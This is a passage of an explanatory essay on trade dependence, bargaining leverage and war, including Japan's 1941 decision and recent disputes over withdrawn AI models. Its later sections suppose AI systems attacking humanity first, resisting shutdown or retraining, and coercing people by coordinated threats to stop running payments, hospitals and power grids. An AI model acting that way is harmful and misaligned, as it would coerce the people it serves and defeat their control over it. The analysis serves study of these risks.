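Crescenzi's estimates of exit costs may explain another part of the disagreement. When a partner accounted for more than about 3 percent of a country's trade, countries that had difficulty adjusting their imports faced more economic and diplomatic threats. When the partner's share was above about 4 percent, countries with this difficulty experienced less military conflict. Below those levels, the relationships were reversed. A study that measured only the amount of trade could therefore find more conflict, less conflict or no effect, depending on which pairs of countries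 and which kinds of conflict it covered.

These thresholds are very uncertain because Crescenzi had so few pairings. He also recorded each pairing's most serious event over 27 years. The United States and Japan had more than 700 recorded events, while Canada and Germany had events on only five days, so there were many more chances for a serious event between the busier pair.

Still, his distinction between kinds of conflict helps reconcile the studies. Gartzke and colleagues cite a study by Gartzke and Dong-Joon Jo, which found that pairs of liberal states had fewer military disputes but more nonmilitary ones. Unequal dependence may likewise lead to more threats about trade but not more wars, as Thoenig's model would suggest.

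### Threats that never become sanctions

Economic sanctions are one place to look for the results of such threats, but researchers disagree about how often sanctions work. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and their colleagues judged that about a third of the cases since 1914 had been at least partly successful. Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He thought that in many of the others, military force had decided the outcome or the target had never really given in.

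Even an accurate count of these cases would be a poor measure of leverage, because the most effective threats never lead to sanctions. In Crescenzi's model, a target that would give in after a break always does better to give in beforehand and avoid the exit cost. Each side in the model knows what the other will do, so imposed sanctions never succeed. In reality, some succeed after a delay, for example because the target underestimated its losses or thought the other side was bluffing.

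Counting only the sanctions that governments impose can greatly understate how often threats work. In a hypothetical set of 100 threats to cut off trade, 40 targets give in at once. The threatening government backs down in 20 cases and imposes sanctions in the other 40, and 10 of those sanctions work. The success rate for imposed sanctions is 25 percent, although half of the threats worked.

In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), Daniel Drezner found evidence that governments won more when a dispute ended with a threat than when they had to impose sanctions. Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi have since built a database of 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005 that includes threats as well as imposed sanctions.

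Counting threats corrects one bias but leaves another, because governments choose whom to threaten. If they mostly threaten partners they expect to give in, their success rate will be higher than it would be against other countries. A database of threats also leaves out governments that concede before anyone threatens them, as Baldwin thought Japan might do for Saudi Arabia. Some sanctions have little to do with winning concessions. A government may impose them to satisfy its voters or weaken an enemy, and may be content with the result even if the target never changes its policy.

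## Why the prospect of deeper dependence can cause conflict

A country that relies on a partner has a reason to stay at peace with it, because it would lose the trade in a war. But if it expects to rely on that partner much more in a few years, it may also have a reason to fight now. It can foresee the demands the partner could then make, and a break would hurt it less today than later.

### The commitment problem

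War destroys lives and property, so both sides would do better to agree on the likely outcome without fighting. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), gave two main reasons why even rational governments may fail to do this. Each side may misrepresent its strength or determination to get a better deal. Even if neither does, they may face a commitment problem, in which a party that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms.

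As an illustration, suppose A and B dispute a good worth 1 in each period, such as the income from a port. If they fight now, each can expect 0.4 in every period, and the war destroys the other 0.2. B buys its fuel from A and will soon be unable to get it elsewhere. After that, a fight would leave B with only 0.1 in each period, so A will be able to make B settle for 0.1. The most A can offer B for keeping the peace is the whole good now and 0.1 in each later period. If B values all periods equally, its choices come out like this:

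| Length of the dispute | B's total if it fights now | B's total if it waits |
|---|---|---|
| Two periods | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Three periods | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Four periods | 1.6 | 1.3 |

B waits if the dispute lasts two periods and fights if it lasts four. Over four periods, an even split would give each side 2 and a war only 1.6, so A would promise an even split to avoid war. But once B depended on A's fuel, A could demand 0.9, and B would do no better by fighting. B can foresee this, so the promise does not change its decision.

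Fearon pointed out that a declining state may fight even if it does not fear an attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. One of his examples was the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained great bargaining power over the United States, which relied on oil.

Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), found the same problem in explanations of democratic transitions, civil wars and preventive wars. Bargaining breaks down when power is about to shift by more than the parties would save by not fighting. In a simple case where A's chance of winning rises once and both states are very patient, B attacks if:

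Rise in A's chance of winning × share of the good that survives a war > share that the war destroys

Suppose A and B are bargaining over a good, and a war would destroy a fifth of it. B attacks if A's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points.

A gradual shift may not cause a war. Powell describes another of Fearon's models, in which states bargain over land that also makes its owner stronger. If strength rises smoothly with land, the states never fight. The rising state makes a series of demands, each just small enough that the other accepts it rather than fight. The weaker state can therefore lose a great deal without ever having a good moment to resist.

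In the laboratory experiments reported in *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015), conflict was much more common when players faced a commitment problem. When power was about to shift, whether players also had private information made no significant difference to how often conflict occurred.

### A model of growing dependence

Fearon and Powell were mostly concerned with shifts in military strength. Benson, Smith and Dong (2024), in *Economic Dependence, Political Leverage, and War*, held military strength constant and let economic dependence grow instead. Their model has two states, here called A and B, that trade with each other and dispute a political issue over an endless series of periods. Each period begins with low dependence and runs as follows until that dependence deepens:

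1. Either state may end the trade. Both then pay a one-time adjustment cost, for example to find new suppliers or build new pipelines.
2. A demands a share of the disputed issue. B either accepts or goes to war.
3. If they are still at peace and trading, both receive the benefit of trade. There is then a fixed chance that their dependence deepens, which permanently raises the adjustment cost each would pay.

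War ends the bargaining permanently. Each state gets its expected share of the issue, minus the cost of fighting and its adjustment cost, plus whatever part of the trade survives. Benson and colleagues note that enemies often keep trading, as the Netherlands and Spain did during the Eighty Years' War.

If dependence is not going to deepen any further, the two states stay at peace, however unequal they are. The largest demand that B will accept is:

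A's chance of winning + B's cost of fighting + trade benefit B would lose + B's adjustment cost, spread over time

Suppose these are 0.4, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.2. A can then take 0.75 of the issue, compared with 0.55 if B could replace the trade without adjustment costs. B loses 0.2 in every period because of its dependence, but it would do no better by fighting. As in the earlier static bargains, dependence changes the terms of the deal but doesn't prevent one.

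War becomes possible when one state, B, is about to become more dependent on another, A. B knows that it will have to concede more later, so it demands better terms now as compensation. A agrees in order to reach the point where it has more leverage.

If the expected rise is large enough, even the whole issue is too little compensation. Suppose that the states are very patient and that B would pay almost no adjustment cost today. B then fights if:

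Chance that dependence deepens × B's later adjustment cost > A's chance of winning + B's cost of fighting + trade benefit B would lose

With the same figures as before, the right-hand side is 0.55. If dependence has a 20 percent chance of deepening in each period, B fights if its later adjustment cost would be more than 2.75 times the value of the whole issue in one period. If the chance is only 5 percent, the cost has to be more than 11 times that value. Slow growth in dependence is therefore much less dangerous than fast growth. War is also less likely if it would destroy more of the trade, which is the old argument for a commercial peace.

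Only A makes offers in this version, so it can use its full leverage. Benson and colleagues report that their main findings hold when either state can make the offer, though war then occurs only if dependence is very unequal.

It is harder to explain what B gains by fighting. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, criticised the standard theory of preventive war for not explaining how fighting solves the commitment problem. B might do well in a war and still need A's fuel afterwards. To escape its dependence, B would have to capture another source, learn to manage without the fuel, or win terms that A could not later change.

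### Ending trade to keep the peace

The two states can also avoid the war by ending their trade before they depend on it. In the model, A will do this, even though A is the state that would have gained leverage. Suppose trade is worth 0.3 to each state per period, a third of it would survive a war, and fighting would cost the two states 0.2 between them. If B would fight rather than become dependent, A prefers to give up the trade, because the 0.1 that would survive is worth less than the cost of the war.

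The two states can often do better by limiting trade without ending it. A cap on one supplier's share of the market, for example, would limit how far B's dependence could grow and so give B less reason to fight. Both states prefer limited trade to unlimited trade that ends in war. But a temporary reduction in dependence can backfire. If B makes a break in trade cheaper today but still expects one to be very expensive later, the coming rise in cost is larger, and B has more reason to fight now.

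Benson and colleagues use these options to explain why wars over growing dependence are rare. The explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a war can count as evidence that dependence was growing too fast and peace as evidence that governments managed it well.

Their advice also assumes that each state knows how much the other would lose from a war. In *The Fragmentation Paradox*, Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025) modelled rivals whose negotiations may fail. In the model, both the rivals' concessions and their risk of war depend on how much they would lose from a war. They then applied the model to Russia and Ukraine in *Can sanctions deter wars?* (2026), and found that Ukraine's move away from trade with Russia after 2014 reduced Ukraine's economic exposure to a war but also made war more likely. Cutting trade can remove the fear of future demands, but it also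 removes a reason not to fight, and a government may not know in advance which effect will be larger.

### Copeland's theory of trade expectations

The political scientist Dale Copeland argued that the fear of losing trade is more dangerous. According to his trade expectations theory, set out in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), a dependent state stays peaceful as long as it expects good access to markets and materials. If it expects to lose that access, it may fight to secure what it needs, or to avoid facing its rivals later when it is weaker.

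Suppose a country gets 10 a year from peace with trade, 2 from peace without trade, and 5 from a war. It prefers peace if it thinks trade is at least 38 percent likely to continue. A statistician who looked only at current trade could not tell whether the country was confident that trade would continue or was about to attack.

Expectations about trade can also worsen by themselves. A state that is unsure its supplier will keep trading may seize territory or build up its navy, which gives the supplier a reason to restrict trade further. Copeland called this a "trade-security spiral".

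In Copeland's theory, the dependent state fears having too little trade with its partner in future, while in the model by Benson and colleagues it fears needing that trade too much. Either way, it expects peace to become less attractive. But Copeland argues that cutting trade confirms the dependent state's fears and makes war more likely, whereas Benson and colleagues find that cutting it early enough can prevent war. An extension of their model covers something like Copeland's case, in which outside events may end the trade. Their example is the Second Opium War, which they think Britain fought partly because a rebellion in China threatened its trade in tea, silk and opium.

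Copeland examined 40 periods of conflict among great powers between 1790 and 1991. He judged that economic interdependence had mattered in 30 of them and that his theory fitted about 87 percent of those. Morelli and Sonno (2017), in *On Economic Interdependence and War*, objected that Copeland had studied only periods that involved conflict. If trade usually keeps states at peace, most of the evidence would come from periods when no crisis occurred. Benjamin Fordham made the same objection in a roundtable on Copeland's book (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues 2016), and suggested the calm relations between Britain and the United States after their 1895–96 dispute over Venezuela's border as a missing case.

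Morelli and Sonno also reanalysed data on many pairs of countries and found fewer military disputes between those that did more of their trade with each other. This supports the ordinary commercial peace argument. It is weaker evidence against Copeland, because they measured past trade and not what governments expected.

### Japan's decision in 1941

Japan attacked the United States and the Asian colonies of Britain and the Netherlands within a few months of losing most of its foreign oil, so supporters of both theories have cited the case. In the mid-1930s the United States supplied about 80 percent of Japan's oil and 75 percent of its scrap iron. After Japan invaded China in 1937, the US government gradually restricted sales. It discouraged exports of aircraft in 1938 and of technology for making aviation fuel in 1939, and in 1940 it stopped sales of aviation fuel and scrap iron to Japan.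 Japan looked for other supplies in Southeast Asia, especially in the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

Benson and colleagues argue that Japan attacked because it expected to depend heavily on Southeast Asia soon. They stress that the Japanese government made its plans before the full oil embargo. On 2 July 1941 it decided to push south even if this led to war with Britain and the United States. Washington froze Japan's assets later that month, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and the freeze soon became an almost complete oil embargo.

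The idea of a southern war predated the embargo, but the dates fit Copeland's theory at least as well. Benson and colleagues quote a Japanese navy study from August 1940, which concluded that an American embargo on scrap iron and oil would force Japan to attack the Dutch East Indies. The study made the attack depend on a loss of trade and did not warn that the Dutch would use growing trade to extract political concessions. Japan made its final decision for war only on 1 December 1941, not in the policy of 2 July.

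The case also fits the model poorly because Japan went to war largely to capture oil, whereas states in the basic model cannot profit from conquest. Benson and colleagues report that their results hold when they allow for conquest, but the fear of being exploited by a trading partner then becomes harder to distinguish from an ordinary wish to seize resources.

The American oil embargo on Japan tested the advice to cut trade early, and in this case the advice failed. Lehmann (2009) concluded that the United States deliberately used the embargo to exploit Japan's economic weakness. The embargo gave Japan's leaders a deadline. At the end of July, Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the emperor that the oil would last two years, or 18 months if Japan went to war. Each month of delay reduced the stock and made a later war harder to fight.

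The prospect of deeper dependence may also explain why a weaker state would attack a stronger one. *Growth, Import Dependence and War* (Bonfatti and O'Rourke, 2014) argues that reliance on imports can give a rising power a reason to attack the leading power first, whereas theories of preemptive war usually predict the reverse. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) similarly argues that a stronger state may try to limit a weaker state's growth for its own security, and that the weaker state may then prefer war.

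An economic explanation leaves out much of what made war seem acceptable. Japan needed so much oil partly because it was fighting in China, and Washington wanted it to withdraw. Japan's leaders could have tried to recover the trade by giving up their conquests, but most refused to consider this. Fordham points out that assassinations had helped determine which leaders were left to make the decision. Those who remained valued Japan's standing as a great power so highly that they chose a war many of them expected to lose.

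Japan's leaders also did not carefully compare the likely results of war and peace, as these models assume a state would. John Mueller cites political scientist Warner Schilling's judgement that Japan went to war on a vague and unexamined hope that the United States would accept a compromise. The fear of losing oil explains the timing of the war quite well, but not why Japan's leaders preferred a probable defeat to leaving China.

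### Goldstein's argument about AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued that a commitment problem could lead to war between people and AI systems. He considered future systems that could replace human labour across much of the economy, had goals that conflicted with people's, and could anticipate what others would do. He also assumed that these systems would be roughly as powerful as humanity, since much weaker ones would pose little threat and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain.

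Goldstein expects AI systems to become more powerful for three reasons: developers can improve models fairly predictably by using more data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly as models grow, and AI systems that help build better AI systems could make progress much faster. People who foresaw this growth would expect any agreement with AI to get worse for them, so they might attack while they still had a good chance of winning. AI systems that expected such an attack might attack first.

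Some agreements would change the balance of power. If AI systems accepted an off switch, people could use it to force further concessions. If people let the systems improve themselves, the systems would be stronger in the next negotiation. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to it would shift some power. Judging by Fearon's model of bargaining over land, the parties might still reach a peaceful agreement if each step were small. Goldstein acknowledges that gradual shifts are easier to bargain over, so he worries most about sudden ones.

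Dependence could create the same problem without any change in military strength. Suppose AI systems never became better at fighting, but hospitals, power companies and armies gradually lost the ability to work without them. Losing the systems would harm people more each year, so AI systems that could threaten to stop working would be able to demand more.

This complicates Goldstein's proposal to give AI systems property and contract rights so that they can trade with people and both sides have more to lose from war. A steady amount of trade should have this effect, but trade that makes people more dependent every year would also increase the concessions they expected to make later. By the reasoning of Benson and colleagues, such trade would be safer if it grew only as fast as people could maintain other ways of doing the work.

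The comparison with states is closest on the problem of trusting promises. No court could enforce an agreement against AI systems that people could no longer control, and a new model might not keep a promise made by an older one. AI systems would also have reason to distrust people, who could promise to leave a system running and later delete or retrain it. Totschnig (2025), in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, argues that an AI system might come to see people as a threat to its existence and try to eliminate them.

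People have an advantage over AI that a declining state usually lacks over a rising one, because they build AI, supply its chips and electricity, and decide which work to give it. A hospital can keep enough trained staff to run without AI, and a government can refuse to connect AI systems to its power grid. Such precautions cost far less than a war. If dependence grows slowly, war is less likely than a long series of small concessions, none of which seems worth resisting.

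But B in the model is a single government that can weigh all its future losses, whereas millions of firms, agencies and individuals decide separately how much to rely on AI. Suppose each of 1,000 firms can gain 5 by relying on AI. Each firm that does so strengthens the bargaining position of AI systems, and every firm later loses 0.01 through worse terms. A firm's own choice brings it a gain of 5 and a loss of only 0.01, so all 1,000 rely on AI. Each then loses 10 from the combined effect and ends up 5 worse off than if none had done so.

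A law that stopped all 1,000 firms from relying on AI would therefore benefit every firm. But if half the firms were in another country without such a law, those 500 would each gain 5 from AI and lose 5 to worse terms, while the firms that obeyed the law would each lose 5 and gain nothing.

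## Who holds the leverage from human reliance on AI today

The example of the 1,000 firms depends on the assumption that a firm that relies on AI would lose a lot by stopping. The number of users does not show how much they would lose. ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025, but someone who uses it to find recipes would lose very little without it. A fair comparison has to weigh what people would lose by ending the relationship against what AI systems would lose.

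People can also lose more when they stop having access to AI than they gained by adopting it. Hirschman equated dependence with gain, but this holds only if a party can eventually go back to what it did before, and people who stop practising a skill may not be able to. Suppose doctors at a clinic find growths in 30 percent of patients without AI and 38 percent with it, but their unaided rate falls to 24 percent while they use it. Adopting the AI raised the clinic's detection rate by 8 percentage points, but losing it would lower the rate by 14.

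### Lost skills and interrupted work

The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

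The gastroenterologist Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cautioned that Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which can greatly affect what they find. More of the patients were men after the AI arrived, but this should have raised the detection rate, because doctors find adenomas more often in men. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before.

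In a Norwegian trial, doctors who stopped using AI found polyps of at least 5 millimetres about as often as they had before they started using it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may fade once doctors stop using AI.

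The Norwegian results do not rule out a fall from 28 percent to about 23 percent among the experienced doctors. Those doctors had also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Some hospitals can stop using AI without losing anything. Zhou's own hospital stopped after trying it for three months and seeing no improvement.

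Programmers who use AI may fail to learn a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library and gave half the programmers AI help. Those with AI did not finish the tasks significantly faster, and they averaged 50 percent on a quiz soon afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others.

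METR, a research group that evaluates AI, pays programmers to do some tasks with AI and others without. In February 2026 it reported that recruiting had become harder because more programmers did not want to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. This comes closer to measuring exit cost than a count of users does, because the programmers turned down money to avoid giving up AI. But $50 an hour is low pay for an experienced programmer, so some may have had better offers.

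Software companies would probably lose less without AI than the amount of code it writes suggests. According to MIT Sloan (September 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent.

Sudden interruptions show the effects of losing access to AI in the first few days. After Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in spring 2023, OpenAI blocked it there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those elsewhere in Europe. In their first analysis, output in Italy fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more people there used tools to bypass the block. In a later analysis with more programmers, the less experienced ones briefly produced more without ChatGPT. These results are a poor guide to the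 effects of a cutoff in 2026, because AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

### Reliance in real conversations

People can also rely on AI to decide what to believe and what to do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. The most common severe problem was a potential to distort beliefs, for example by confirming a user's belief that they were the target of a conspiracy. It appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300.

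Sharma and colleagues also rated how much users relied on AI. At the severe level, users could not function without it, for example when someone wrote that they couldn't get through the day. More than one conversation in 10,000 reached this level. At that rate, if people had 100 million conversations a day, over 10,000 would be severe. These rates are uncertain because the AI ratings only had to fall within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, which is a loose standard for counting something so rare. The ratings met that standard over 95 percent of the time.

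In this study, Sharma and colleagues do not count a person as disempowered just for losing a skill. Their example is someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS but can still go wherever they want. The lost skill still matters a great deal for leverage, because a sailor who cannot navigate without GPS depends on whoever runs the satellites, even if GPS has always worked perfectly.

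Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Companies that compete for users' approval may therefore have little commercial reason to discourage this kind of reliance.

### What AI still needs from people

Without people, today's AI systems would stop. How soon would depend on what people stopped doing:

| What AI needs | What people do | What would happen if they stopped |
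|---|---|---|
| Legal permission | Grant permits and decide which models companies may offer | A company could have to switch off a model within hours |
| Electricity | Run power stations and grids | Data centres would shut down when their backup power ran out |
| Repair | Replace broken chips, cables and cooling equipment | Computing capacity would shrink over months |
| Chip making | Run the factories and the long supply chains behind them | Existing chips would wear out without replacements |
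| Construction | Build data centres and connect them to the grid | Capacity would stop growing |

Several of these needs have supply chokepoints. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print their finest patterns. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* adds that chips and data centres also need the rare earths that China refines. It cites an International Energy Agency projection that data centres' annual electricity use will rise from 415 terawatt-hours to 945 by 2030, about as much as Japan uses now.

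AI companies have automated some of the work of handling faults. When Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips in 2024, unexpected failures, mostly of hardware, interrupted training 419 times in 54 days. Engineers had to intervene substantially only three times, because software restarted the job and avoided the faulty machines. But software cannot replace a burnt-out chip, so a data centre with no technicians would gradually run out of working machines.

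Robots may eventually do this work. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid robot running its Gemini Robotics 2.5 models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. That was a repeated task, but a repair can involve many different steps. A robot with a 96 percent chance of completing each of ten steps would finish the whole repair only about two times in three. The same month, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Neither result comes close to self-sufficiency, though models from a few years earlier could not have achieved either.

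People as a whole could therefore harm AI systems far more by ending the relationship than the systems could harm them. But this power is very unevenly divided among people. If a technician refused to replace chips, someone else would soon do it, while a government or an AI company can switch off a model that millions of people use.

### Why easy switching does not reduce reliance on AI

No AI supplier acting alone can use a company's whole dependence on AI against it when the company can switch to a rival. Suppose the current supplier's model is worth 100 a year to the company, a rival's would be worth 97, and switching would cost 2. Losing the current supplier would then cost the company 5 in the first year. Losing every supplier would cost it 100, plus the value of any skills its staff had lost.

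Downloadable models limit that power further, because nobody can withdraw a model that a company has copied to its own computers. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. An American agency barred from using Chinese software therefore has a worse fallback than a company that can use either model.

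The losses from a gap of several months also depend on how the model is used. An office that drafts letters would hardly notice going back to a model as good as last summer's, but a bank defending itself against attackers with the newest models might be in serious trouble. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. A company with its own copy of a downloadable model also still depends on suppliers of chips and electricity to run it.

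Changing models can be harder than one would expect from benchmarks. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, a study of GPT-4o's users, Wu (2026) points out that a functionally similar model may not suit the habits people have built around an old one. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, argue that an AI company also gains power by keeping a long record of its dealings with each user, which the user cannot reproduce. Their argument is theoretical, but it suggests a practical test, which is whether the record does much less to keep users when they can take a usable copy to a competitor.

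Several suppliers may also have outages at the same time. On 18 November 2025, a fault at the internet company Cloudflare interrupted both ChatGPT and Claude, so even customers with accounts at both could have lost access to both.

Easy switching between suppliers may even increase reliance on AI as a whole. A hospital that can change suppliers within a week has less reason to fear any one of them, so it may feel safe cutting the staff it would need to work without AI. Competition limits what each supplier can demand, but the hospital becomes more dependent on AI overall.

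A government with authority over all the suppliers could still use that total dependence. Just Security reports that American institutions produced 40 notable AI models in 2025, compared with three from Europe. A European ministry that can choose among five American companies would in effect have a single partner if Washington could order all five to stop serving it, as in the earlier example of the small country whose trading partners acted together. France and South Korea have backed or built models of their own. Canada has committed $2 billion to AI infrastructure, but American cloud companies still run important parts of it.

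Just Security's conclusion that dependence alone creates leverage is too strong, for the reason Baldwin gave about Saudi oil. Disputes in which someone withdrew a model, or threatened to, are better evidence of leverage.

### GPT-4o's users and OpenAI

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it introduced GPT-5. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days. The programmer Willison (2025) wrote in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that he had not expected OpenAI to retire its older models the same day. Users protested within hours, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying subscribers.

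These users depended on OpenAI for a model they could not get elsewhere. OpenAI depended on them for subscriptions and did not want complaints to spoil the launch of GPT-5. The users could cancel or protest, which Hirschman called "exit" and "voice" in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. OpenAI gave in, probably because keeping an old model available for a while cost little.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest. About 13 percent described relying on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and about 27 percent expressed an emotional attachment to it. A rival model could do much of the same work but could not easily replace one that users saw as a particular companion. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are a poor guide to how most users felt.

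OpenAI then made itself less dependent on this group. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. It used their complaints to improve the personality of its newer models and gave users more control over the models' tone. By January 2026, only 0.1 percent of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. OpenAI announced on 29 January that it would retire the model from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February. Users protested again, but OpenAI did not reverse the decision.

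The 0.1 percent figure understates the group's importance. Only paying subscribers could choose GPT-4o, so the share of them who did must have been higher. Even 0.1 percent of hundreds of millions of users could be several hundred thousand people. But they had already used their strongest threat, and most other customers had switched to other models.

Some users tried to escape their dependence. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described attempts to recreate the model. In October 2026, a campaigner asked OpenAI to release the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, but not its training data or methods, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (量子位, 2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power could run GPT-4o without OpenAI's consent. Meanwhile,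 OpenAI was closing developers' remaining access. It scheduled the oldest version for shutdown on 23 October, and its developer forum lists another GPT-4o shutdown for 14 January 2027.

One critic quoted by VentureBeat argued that GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. If so, a model can gain defenders without making a threat or planning anything. But the users, not the model, bargained with OpenAI, and OpenAI decided the outcome both times.

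### The withdrawal of two Claude models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic argued that the order forced it to disable both models for everyone. Willison (2026), who was sending Fable 5 a test message about once a minute that evening, received a reply at 6:57 pm Pacific time and an error message at 6:59.

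Anthropic depended on the US government for permission to offer its models, and the government did not have to negotiate. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, officials worried that users might bypass safeguards meant to limit Fable 5's use in cyberattacks. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and complained that it had not received detailed written evidence, but it obeyed the export-control order the same day. Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls in this way.

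Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after a review of its security concerns. Anthropic had given way first, without conditions, and had worked with officials in the meantime, so the government's decision was not a clear retreat.

Anthropic's customers lost the models though they had no part in the dispute. Their losses were probably small, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and the error message directed them to Opus 4.8, an older Claude model. Withdrawing a model that hospitals had used for two years would cause much more trouble. The case is therefore strong evidence of the government's power over an AI company, but much weaker evidence of what the government could obtain from the company's customers.

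The government also exerts power over AI companies through requests. An executive order that month called for a voluntary system of government access to leading models before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI later limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. According to an October 2026 analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, the United States by then had a licensing system in practice.

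### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic tried to set conditions on a government, seeking assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and threatened to treat the company as a security risk. At the end of February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. In March the Pentagon formally labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" (Arab News, *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*, 2026), which threatened the company's business with defence contractors as well as its government work.

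The Pentagon needed Claude too, at least for a time. Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Anthropic's products, and the targeting system Maven reportedly still ran Claude when the United States began its war on Iran on 28 February. Anthropic could therefore have caused serious short-term disruption by withdrawing its model. But the military could replace Claude over several months, while Anthropic had no comparable customer to turn to.

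Neither side gave up its main demand. Anthropic kept its two conditions and lost government business, while the Pentagon kept its designation of the company and had to find other suppliers. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

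The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On this reasoning, a government may drop a supplier for what the supplier could do to it later, as well as for what the supplier has already done. The Pentagon would have less to fear from a model that it ran on its own computers and the developer could not change or switch off.

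Anthropic's position was weak mainly because OpenAI was ready to sign. If every leading American company had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use weaker models or try to compel the companies by law.

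## Whether AI that still needs people could coerce them

In the disputes over GPT-4o, the withdrawn Claude models and the Pentagon's contracts, users, companies and governments bargained with one another. No AI system made a demand of its own. For AI to coerce people while it still relied on them, four things would have to be true:

1. People would lose more than AI by a break.
2. Some AI system, or a group of systems, wants something that people would refuse if they had a free choice.
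3. It can credibly threaten to stop working.
4. People can neither replace it in time nor impose a comparable cost on it.

### Who would lose more

AI could put pressure on people by threatening to stop one service without ending the whole relationship. It could do this even though people can cut off the electricity that every AI system needs, so it seems clear that they would not lose more than AI from a complete break. Suppose AI systems run a country's payments, hospitals and power grid. The payments system threatens to stop unless people grant a concession that would make them lose 20. People would lose 5 a week during a stoppage, and a replacement would take ten weeks to install, so they would lose 50 by refusing.

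If the payments system acted alone, its threat to stop working would be hard to believe. People could switch it off as soon as it stopped without losing anything more, so a system that wanted to keep running would go on working. The payments system would have much less to fear if the hospital and grid systems also stopped whenever people switched it off, because switching it off might then cost people 100 a week.

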